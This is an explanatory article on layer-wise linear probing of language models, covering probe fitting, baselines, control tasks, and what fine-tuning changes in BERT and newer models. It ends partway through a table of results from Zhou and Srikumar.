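# Layer-wise linear probing of language models and what fine-tuning changes

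## How a linear probe reads a property from each layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a neural network's internal activations to predict a property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Researchers can train a separate probe at each layer of a language model and plot accuracy against depth to see where a linear rule can recover the property. They can then compare the curves from before and after fine-tuning to study what it changed. This comparison takes little compute, but the results depend on many choices that the curves don't show.

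Alain and Bengio introduced layer-by-layer probing for image recognition in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they compared their probes to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. In the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2022), Belinkov traces similar work on language to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. Most of the review covers the method's weaknesses, especially missing baselines and the difference between the information a classifier can extract from a model and how the model uses it.

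### Hidden states and the stages of training

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. The hidden state is the vector for one token after a given layer. It has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, and 1,024 in the small Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. Each layer adds a correction to the existing vector, h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ), so information from an early layer can survive to a late one. Inside each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. In most current language models, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for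 every possible next token.

A base model has only been pre-trained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Everything after pre-training is called post-training. Instruction tuning continues the training on pairs of instructions and good responses. Preference optimisation then trains the model towards responses that human raters, or a model standing in for them, ranked above the alternatives. These steps change the weights in the layers but normally not the number of layers or the length of the hidden state, so layer 12 of a base model corresponds to layer 12 of its tuned version.

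### The formula and the procedure

For a property with two values, the probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of d weights, b is a single offset, and sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) squeezes any score s into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the input has the property. A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and the points with that score form a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the space of hidden states. For more than two classes Alain and Bengio use one set of weights per class and the softmax function, which generalises the sigmoid.

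Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the logistic loss, averaged over the training examples:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the example has the property and 0 if it does not. A score of 2 gives p = 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the property is present and 2.13 if it is absent, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The loss is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. In practice, most researchers add a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to keep the weights small.

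The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Label the inputs, for example 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.
2. Choose a token position, or a pooling rule that turns the many token vectors of an input into one.
3. Freeze the model, run every input through it, and store the resulting vector for each layer.
4. Fit one probe per layer on the training inputs.
5. Measure each probe's accuracy on held-out inputs, which took no part in the fitting.

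Researchers differ most at the second step. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages over all tokens, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages over the last eight. Experiments on BERT, an early transformer for text, show that this choice can change the result, so a comparison of two models has to make the same choice for both.

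The choice of penalty strength, λ, affects a probe's accuracy. Gao and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on six datasets, using about 64% of each dataset for training, 16% for choosing λ and 20% for the final test. Choosing λ separately for each layer raised accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.08 percentage points compared with using a fixed value. An unsuitable penalty could therefore by itself produce a gap of about three points between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Gao and colleagues also rescale each coordinate of the hidden state to a common spread before fitting the probe. They compute the scaling from the training inputs alone, so that no information from the test data leaks into the probe.

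### Reading a layer profile

The layer profile is probe accuracy plotted against layer number. Suppose a base model and its instruction-tuned successor have five layers each, and a researcher tests every probe on the same 200 held-out items:

| Layer | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The onset layer is the first layer where the probe's accuracy passes a stated threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, fine-tuning moves the onset from layer 3 to layer 2. The peak layer, where accuracy is highest, moves from layer 4 to layer 5.

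An accuracy a measured on n items has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), which is about 0.02 for an accuracy of 0.90 on 200 items. The base model's 0.90 at layer 4 and the tuned model's 0.91 differ by two items out of 200, well within that error. The difference at layer 2, 0.61 against 0.82, is 42 items, which is too large to be sampling error. The onset is less reliable than that difference, because the tuned model's 0.82 clears the threshold by less than one standard error. With a threshold of 0.60, which Reblitz-Richardson uses, the onset would be layer 2 in both models, and tuning would appear not to have moved it. The peak is less reliable still, since the base model's two best layers differ by only four items. Reblitz-Richardson found that the peak layer in one analysis of a 7-billion-parameter model changed when the probes were refitted from a different random start.

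Probe accuracy can rise with depth even though later layers, taken over all tokens together, contain no more information about the input than earlier ones. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so that information can only stay the same or shrink. Alain and Bengio made this point about image models. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they list, because the later layers had rearranged existing information into a form that a linear rule can use. In a language model, accuracy can also rise because attention can carry information to the probed token from elsewhere in the prompt.

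A layer profile can also be flat because accuracy is close to its ceiling at every layer, which hides any differences between them. Reblitz-Richardson probed 37 checkpoints from the early pre-training of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers, for the difference between morally loaded and neutral sentences. Mean accuracy over the layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed over the remaining 32,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the hidden states and recorded how much each probe tolerated before its accuracy fell below 0.6. After light fine-tuning on moral stories, bare moral statements or unrelated text, all three models had a peak accuracy of 0.740 to 0.750, but the one trained on bare statements tolerated less noise on average (5.63, against 6.94 and 7.38) and had ten fragile layers, where the others had six or seven. Two models with the same layer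 profile may thus encode a property with quite different robustness to noise. Noise tolerance is harder to compare across layers, because activations in OLMo-2 grow about eightfold from early to late layers and the same noise therefore disturbs the late layers less.

### Why a perfect fit on training data proves nothing

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and probing datasets often have only hundreds of examples. A hyperplane can then usually separate the training data under any labels, even random ones.

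Any set of d + 1 or fewer points in general position in d dimensions is linearly separable under every possible labelling. For d + 1 points, general position means that no single hyperplane contains them all. To prove the claim for d + 1 points, we can write each point as a row of a matrix and append a 1 to each row for the offset b. The resulting matrix is square, and general position makes it invertible. So for any list of targets, with +1 for one class and −1 for the other, exactly one pair (w, b) solves w·h + b = target for every point. The sign of the score then matches the label on every training example. If there are fewer points, we can add more, keeping them in general position, until there are d + 1 and then use the same argument.

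The guarantee ends at d + 2 points, where at least one labelling defeats every hyperplane. Most labellings remain within reach for much longer. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) gives the relevant result, Cover's theorem of 1965: when d is large, a hyperplane can realise almost any labelling of up to roughly 2d points. (Near 2d itself the share is about half.)

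Tsatsos trains probes on 450 prompts, with hidden states of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. If those 450 vectors are in general position, a probe could fit even random labels perfectly. Real hidden states may not meet this condition, since they may lie near a lower-dimensional surface, and two identical prompts with opposite labels would make a perfect fit impossible. Still, Gao and colleagues report that labelled hidden states are often nearly separable. Once a boundary separates the classes, scaling up w and b always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. A penalty on the weights keeps the solution finite, but it doesn't show that the labels are meaningful.

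### Held-out tests and baselines

The first protection against memorisation is to test the probe on inputs held out of training. A probe that has memorised labels assigned by coin flip scores 100% on its training inputs and about 50% on new ones. The test is more informative when the new inputs differ more from the training inputs. Tsatsos uses XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones containing the same alarming words (killing a person, killing a computer process). He sorts the prompts into eight groups by type rather than splitting them at random, then trains on seven groups and tests on the eighth, so that no test prompt has a near-duplicate in the training set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also leaves entire types of scenario out of training.

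Picking the best layer can undo this protection. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) includes a test that randomly shuffles the training labels, which mark whether a medical answer is correct. Probes are scored by area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.488 across all layers, close to guessing, but the best layer in one model reached 0.622, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 with the real labels. Anyone who scans thirty layers and reports the highest score will find some apparent signal in noise. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the best layer on validation data and reporting its accuracy on test data.

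A probe can score well on held-out data even if the model has learned nothing about the property. The random-model baseline checks for this by repeating the experiment on a network with random weights. Probes on such networks do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for handwritten digits and found that its random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%. Random layers transform the input but preserve much of the information a probe can use. Only the margin over this baseline is evidence of anything the model learned.

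The word-only baseline trains the same kind of classifier on the text alone, usually represented as counts of words or short strings of letters. In Tsatsos's experiments on XSTest, a dataset designed to make word counts useless, the best text classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for probes on four base models. On OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.640 and the weakest of the four probes reached only 0.669.

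*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) shows that a probe can score well on a dataset where surface features alone nearly separate the classes. A probe on Qwen3-0.6B distinguished mathematics problems from trivia questions with 99.75% accuracy, but word counts alone reached 96%. In an earlier version of the dataset, prompt length alone reached about 96.5%. A shuffled-label control can't detect this problem, because shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the text, including the link to vocabulary. Nabi's control scored 48.75%, close to chance. Format can mislead in the same way, and in one study of reasoning types it explains a probe's perfect accuracy.

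### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also succeed by memorising words. If "table" is nearly always a noun, a probe for parts of speech can do well by recognising the word in the hidden state and recalling its usual tag, even if the hidden state doesn't represent grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise by training it on a control task. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Because the words recur in the test sentences, memorising them also improves test accuracy. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

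The hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. A linear probe on the first of these layers reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra flexibility improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but memorisation of the random tags by more than 20, which is a good part of why linear probes remain the default.

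Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer rely on it. Accuracy alone would also suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech, because an untrained network reached 96.3%. The untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6.

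The argument for this measure assumes that the hidden states cannot contain the random tags, so success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption with a probe that prompts the model instead of fitting a classifier to its activations. It reports 74.48% accuracy on the random tags for this method, which its other tests had marked as the most selective. Although the tags are random, the control task requires only word identity, which the hidden states do encode. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily word identity can be read from the hidden states. That combination may be what one wants when comparing layers, but it is less convincing as a measure of the probe alone.

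The control-task design is also hard to apply to whole prompts instead of words, as Belinkov notes, because prompts seldom repeat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as random labels on the inputs. But if each prompt gets a fresh random label, held-out accuracy on the control task is about 50% by construction, so selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus chance. A useful control needs random labels that follow some structure a probe might exploit.

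*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) finds such a structure in the position of hidden states within a written chain of reasoning. Its probes predict which of these states will lead a model to the right answer when copied into another run, and earlier states do so more often. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can use only position. Another control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

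*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender trains a probe on a small block of data, uses it to compress the next block's labels, retrains on both blocks, and continues. The code is shorter when the probe can learn the property from fewer examples. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a neural-network probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags, but the parts of speech took 96 kilobits to transmit and the random tags took 515. This difference in code length appears without any tuning of the probe.

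### Plots and clusters

Many studies of fine-tuning plot or group hidden states without using a probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and a PCA plot usually shows the first two. t-SNE arranges the points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original space stay close, but it distorts larger distances. k-means sorts the points into k groups. It assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

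None of the three methods uses the labels, so each shows whatever structure is largest. Suppose hidden states vary with a standard deviation of 10 along two directions that reflect topic and length, while along a third direction the two classes are centered at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A two-dimensional PCA plot will show the classes mixed in one cloud. A linear probe will separate them almost without error, because each class mean is five standard deviations from the boundary. Instruction types in OLMo-2 show a similar pattern, overlapping in the plots even though they are separable. Clear clusters can also mislead, because the largest structure in a dataset may be prompt length.

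### Retrained probes and transferred probes

A researcher can compare a base model with its fine-tuned version in two ways. The first is to train a new probe on each model. If both probes succeed, the property is linearly decodable in both models, but the probes may rely on entirely different directions. The second, called probe transfer, is to train a probe on the base model and apply it to the tuned model with the same w, b and scaling. This succeeds only if the old direction still encodes the property.

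Tsatsos applied base models' probes for harmful requests unchanged to their successors, and also trained new probes on the successors. The successors were either instruction-tuned or distilled, meaning that the base model was fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the original probe scored 0.908 AUC on the base model and 0.897 on the distilled successor, while a new probe trained on that successor scored 0.930. The property had therefore become slightly easier to decode, and the original probe missed a little of the information available. Across four model families and both kinds of successor, the transferred probe's AUC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

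During the same fine-tuning, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°. The probe's score depends only on the component of the hidden state along w, so movement at right angles to w doesn't change it. If the classes were two round clouds and the rotation were the only change, a transferred probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, which is 82% to 86% for the distilled models. It kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that don't affect the probe's score, but treats the pattern as exploratory. It did not hold consistently for the instruction-tuned models.

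AUC also doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount, because it measures only whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones. With the decision threshold unchanged, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts in OR-Bench on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The direction still worked well enough, but anyone using the probe as a filter would have had to reset b.

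Nabi's comparison shows that a retrained probe's score may not reveal a change in the model's representations. Probes trained separately on Qwen3-0.6B and on a version that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics problems both reached an AUC of 1.00, but the cosine between their weight vectors averaged only 0.445 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Some of that difference is weak evidence of a change in the model, because with 400 examples in 1,024 dimensions, many different boundaries can separate the classes equally well. The direction between the two class averages is a more reliable measure, and its cosine was about the same, 0.453. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning caused the change. Tsatsos found that other models trained by reinforcement learning had hidden states almost identical to the base model's, with cosines of 0.9998 or more. Nabi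 compared a custom implementation of the base model with a checkpoint that someone else had trained, and differences between those two starting points may account for part of the shift.

### Decodable and used

Neither kind of probe shows that the model relies on the property. The probe is a separate classifier, trained after the model and for a different task. Belinkov cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which every example in the model's training data had the same value of some property, so the model did not need that property for its task. A probe could still predict the property from the hidden states.

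To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read, researchers have to change the model's hidden states and measure the effect. Elazar and colleagues, also covered in Belinkov's review, trained linear probes for a property such as part of speech, erased the directions the probes had found, and repeated this until probes could recover little of the property. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. High probe accuracy before the erasure did not reliably predict a large loss after it. Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier found that shifting hidden states along a probe's gradient improved a language model's handling of subject-verb agreement, on sentences built to test it. So a probe sometimes finds a direction the model uses, but you can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it has.

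Activation patching is a more direct intervention. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the output changes. If copying a state from a true statement's run into a false statement's run flips the model's answer from "false" to "true", something in that state affects the answer. Because this replaces the whole vector, it does not show whether the probe's direction, w, is responsible. To test that direction, the researcher can replace only the component along w.

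The output-head readout, or logit lens, applies the model's final output matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which ranks the possible next tokens as if the model stopped there. It needs no labels or interventions. The tuned lens, a variant, first fits a small linear correction for each layer. The readout shows at which layer the hidden state begins to favour a particular answer. It can miss a property that a probe decodes perfectly if that property doesn't affect the next token.

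A linear probe can also miss information that the model uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes succeed because a transformer's own parts, including its output matrix, read hidden states through linear maps. Their theorem assumes features that such a map can already decode, so it does not establish which properties are linear. They also trained a two-layer transformer on division in modular arithmetic, replacing the usual linear output with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation problems. In runs where it had not arranged the numbers in a circle, the arrangement that makes the task linear, a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%.

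## BERT before and after fine-tuning

Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups probed language models before and after fine-tuning to see what had changed. They all examined BERT, which Google released in 2018, or close relatives of it. Van Aken and colleagues had already plotted the hidden states of BERT models fine-tuned to answer questions, but they made few comparisons with the model before fine-tuning.

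These are small models by current standards. BERT-base, which most of the experiments use, has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, about a seventieth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. ("Base" refers to the model's size, not to whether it has been fine-tuned.) BERT is an encoder, so it turns a text into hidden states and doesn't write a continuation. Its attention runs in both directions, so any token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. In pre-training, it learned to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence followed another.

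Fine-tuning BERT was also narrower than instruction tuning. Researchers added a new output layer to BERT and trained the whole network on a single labelled task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. For tasks about whole sentences, the new layer read only the final hidden state of the CLS token, a marker placed at the start of every input. This training doesn't penalize the model for losing information that the task doesn't need. An instruction-tuned model still has to handle many kinds of requests, so the losses found in BERT may not occur in it.

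### Small losses in grammar and meaning

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) studies BERT-base fine-tuned separately on three tasks. MNLI has 433,000 pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. In the third task, dependency parsing, the model must identify which other word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically.

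They then probed the base model and the three tuned models for eight linguistic properties. Their main probes were small two-layer neural networks, which can find properties that a linear probe would miss. Each probe took as input a learned weighted mix of all 12 layers, so the results show whether a property is recoverable somewhere in the model, but not in which layers. The table below covers five of the eight properties. It gives the base model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 100, and each tuned model's change from that score.

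| Property | Base model | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Constituents (types of phrase) | 84.4 | −24.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference (which words name the same thing) | 95.7 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
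| Relations between two nouns | 79.5 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Of the 24 changes in the full results, 14 were losses of 0.5 to 3 points and nine were smaller than 0.5 points. The one large change was a gain of 4.35 points on constituents after training on parsing, a closely related task. Repeating the fine-tuning from the same checkpoint moved scores by about 0.7 points, so many of the small losses may be noise. A BERT with random weights scored 6 to 40 points lower than pretrained BERT. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not remove the linguistic information BERT had learned.

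A one-point loss can be more serious than it looks when the random-weights baseline is high. On coreference, the trained base model scores only 6.15 points above the random one, and fine-tuning on parsing removed 1.22 of those points, about a fifth of the gain from training. Fine-tuning on SQuAD removed a similar share on semantic roles. These are the worst cases, and most of the information survived even in them.

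Fine-tuning might also preserve a property but make it harder to extract, and a probe's final score might not show this. Merchant and colleagues checked for it with Voita and Titov's description-length method, which gives a shorter code when a probe can learn from fewer examples. They found little difference after fine-tuning for most properties. The clear exception was again fine-tuning on parsing, which made grammatical dependencies easier to learn.

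For a view of individual layers they used structural probes, which look for the shape of a sentence's grammatical tree. Such a probe learns a matrix B that makes

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

match the number of steps between words i and j in the tree, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of the two words. The map B is linear, but the probe predicts distances and so isn't a linear classifier either. After training on parsing, its results improved from about layer 5 onwards. After MNLI and SQuAD they hardly changed, apart from small losses in the last layer.

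Grammatical information survives in the MNLI model, which is a little surprising because earlier experiments found that models tuned on MNLI often answer with shortcuts, such as checking how many words the two sentences share. A probe can still read the information, but the model's answers often don't seem to depend on it.

### Where the model changes

A probe tests for only one property, so a layer may change a great deal without affecting the probe's score. To measure the overall change, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens, first using the base model's hidden states and then the tuned model's. Each layer's score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means that both models arrange the tokens in the same way.

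On sentences from Wikipedia, the MNLI model stayed close to the base model through almost all layers, with a similarity score of 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close up to layer 7 and then diverged quickly. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5, near the point where the structural probes improve. Merchant and colleagues suggest that vanishing gradients, which leave the layers nearest the output with the largest updates, may partly explain why the changes are concentrated in late layers.

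The MNLI and SQuAD models each differed more from the base model on examples from their own dataset than on Wikipedia sentences. Comparing two models only on general text will therefore underestimate what fine-tuning did.

Merchant and colleagues tested whether the changes were necessary, which similarity scores can't show, by freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning and training only the upper ones. MNLI accuracy held up until the freeze reached the last two layers. SQuAD scores fell clearly once three layers or fewer could change, and parsing performance dropped with even fewer layers frozen. The three tasks fall in the same order on the similarity scores, which makes it more credible that the deeper changes in the parsing model were useful.

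Later work found the same concentration in newer language models and in a speech encoder. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after tuning with CKA, a related similarity score, and locates the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) applies linear probes to a 24-layer speech encoder tuned to transcribe Garhwali, an Indian language with little recorded data. In the base model, the best probe was at layer 16 and had a word error rate of 85.8%. After tuning, the best probe was at layer 24 and had an error rate of 46.6%, about the same as the full model. Fine-tuning lowered the error by 9 points at layer 4 and by 53 points at layer 24. These probes test the task the model was tuned for, so a large gain near the output is expected.

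### Other encoders lose more

BERT retains grammatical information unusually well during fine-tuning. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) compared it with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, and XLNet, a model of the same size with a different pre-training task. They tuned each model on six tasks and trained linear probes at every layer for properties of single words, such as part of speech. They also measured selectivity to check that the probes weren't memorising words. For most of the tuned BERT models, the probes were as accurate as on the base model up to layer 9. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to decline around layer 5 and fell in the upper layers by more than 35% and 70%, respectively.

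The difference may come from how widely each model spreads the information. Durrani and colleagues ranked every entry of the hidden states, across all layers, by how much a part-of-speech probe relied on it. A new probe on the lowest-ranked 5% still reached 94.9% accuracy in untuned BERT and 91.2% in untuned XLNet, so both models stored the information many times over. After tuning on QNLI, a task about matching questions to answers, the same 5% test gave 94.6% for BERT and 10.3% for XLNet. Accuracy on XLNet's highest-ranked 5% fell by less than two points, so fine-tuning had removed the information from the lowest-ranked entries but kept it in the highest-ranked ones.

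Durrani and colleagues describe this as a relocation of linguistic knowledge to the lower layers. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) reports something similar after tuning on MNLI. The average layer at which information sits, which the paper calls its centre of gravity, usually moved towards the input. But the average also moves this way when the upper layers lose information and the lower layers gain none, and the paper attributes the shift to losses in the final layers. In Durrani and colleagues' experiments, the tuned RoBERTa and XLNet models didn't reach the accuracy of their base models at any layer. Grammatical information seems to have disappeared from the upper layers of these models rather than moved to lower ones.

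Durrani and colleagues also removed layers to see which ones the tasks needed. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.4% to 61.6% without its bottom six layers, but only to 84.4% without its top six. BERT's fell from 84.0% to 78.4% without the bottom six and to 81.2% without the top six. Durrani and colleagues link this difference to where linguistic information is located in the two models. That is plausible, but removing the bottom layers also gives the remaining ones inputs unlike any in pre-training, which could lower accuracy regardless of what information the removed layers contained.

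All of these comparisons train a new probe on the tuned model. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) includes an early experiment with probe transfer, in which probes trained on the base model are applied unchanged to the tuned one. Its probes are small neural networks that predict what kind of thing a word refers to. After BERT was fine-tuned on part-of-speech tagging, a new probe at layer 11 scored 0.735, which was 0.100 lower than on the base model. In the top layers, transferred probes did worse than new ones, so some of the information there was still available, but along directions that the old probes didn't use.

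### Information that moves to the probed token

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, found that a gain in probe accuracy can depend on which token the probe reads. They trained 390 linear probes on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a compact relative that shares weights across layers. One task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. For every layer, they trained one probe on the hidden state of the CLS token and another on the mean of the sentence's hidden states.

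Each model had been fine-tuned on one of four tasks. The two most informative were CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive). The table shows the change in accuracy on swapped words, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Model | CoLA, CLS token | CoLA, mean | SST-2, CLS token | SST-2, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
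| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

BERT seems to learn a good deal about word order from fine-tuning on CoLA when only the CLS token is probed. This would make sense, since swapping two words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical. However, more than two thirds of the gain disappears with mean pooling. Probe results for the lower half of the network hardly change with either method.

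Suppose two words in a ten-word sentence have swapped places. In the base model, the hidden states of those words and their neighbours may already carry signs of the error, while the CLS state carries few. The mean of the hidden states includes these signs in diluted form, and a linear probe can detect them. During fine-tuning on CoLA, the output layer receives only the CLS state, so the model can lower its loss by using attention to move the evidence there. A probe on the CLS state therefore improves a lot, while a probe on the mean improves much less because the mean already included the evidence.

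If BERT had mainly learned something new about word order, both probes should have improved. The comparison with the base model also suggests that it had not. Mosbach and colleagues found very few cases in which a tuned model's CLS probe did better than a mean-pooled probe on the untuned model, so changing the pooling rule could usually help as much as fine-tuning. The remaining gain of 1.45 points could come from new information, or from old information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Mean pooling is also an imperfect reference, since signals from different tokens can cancel out in the average.

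The choice of pooling method can determine whether fine-tuning appears to help or hurt. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on RTE, a small dataset about whether one text implies another, improved its upper layers' detection of two clauses in the wrong order by 3.27 points with one pooling method but reduced it by 0.48 points with mean pooling.

Mosbach and colleagues looked for the movement in the attention weights themselves. They tuned RoBERTa on CoLA in two ways, once with an output layer that reads the first token and once with one that reads the mean. Then they measured how widely the first token spreads its attention, using the entropy

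H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

where aᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. H is zero if all the attention goes to one token and largest if every token gets the same share. In the model tuned through its first token, entropy rose sharply in the last three layers. In the other model it changed little and fell slightly in the last layer. This is what one would expect if the first token learned to collect information from the rest of the sentence. The evidence is indirect, though, because they didn't block the attention and check whether the gain disappeared. RoBERTa may also be a favourable case. Its pre-training had no task about whole sentences, so its first token had had little reason to summarise them before.

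The losses after SST-2 need a different explanation, because accuracy fell under both pooling rules. Mosbach and colleagues note that the information may be gone, or may remain in a form that a linear probe can't separate. To investigate, they attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned models. These models predicted masked words worse than the base model, especially after SST-2, and replacing layers with their pre-trained versions traced the decline to the last few layers. But the word-prediction layer was trained on the base model's hidden states, so its predictions would also get worse if the information had only changed form.

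### Simpler geometry without much new information

To separate a change of form from a change of content, one can measure the arrangement of the hidden states directly. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, introduced a method that does this without training a probe for the whole task. It sorts labelled hidden states into clusters that each contain a single label and whose convex hulls don't overlap those of other labels. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The procedure works from the bottom up:

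1. Treat every labelled example as a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measured from centre to centre.
3. Merge them if the hull of the merged cluster overlaps no cluster with a different label. If it does, leave them apart and mark the pair so that it doesn't come up again.
4. Repeat until no further merge is possible.

The third step tests whether the hulls of two clusters overlap. They are separate if and only if some hyperplane runs between them, so that w·h + b is at least 1 for every point h in one cluster and at most −1 for every point in the other. A standard linear programming solver can find such a w and b or prove that none exist. To measure the distance between two clusters, Zhou and Srikumar fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both. The gap between the hulls is twice the margin,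 which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point.

Unlike k-means, this method uses the labels. With 17 parts of speech, it can produce as few as 17 clusters, one per label, and a hyperplane can then separate any two labels. If it produces more, at least one label is split into several clusters with other labels between them, and a linear classifier will usually fail to fit that label.

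In a second study, Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, applied the method to five sizes of BERT before and after tuning. The change was greatest in BERT-tiny, which has two layers and 4.4 million parameters. These are the results for its last layer on four of their five tasks:

| Task | Labels | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
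|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 17 | 3,936 | 20 | 90.76 | 91.67 |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 46 | 653 | 46 | 86.74 | 89.04 |
| Function of a preposition | 40 | 402 | 40 | 74.14 | 74.40 |
| Type of question | 50 | 399 | 51 | 68.12 | 84.04 |

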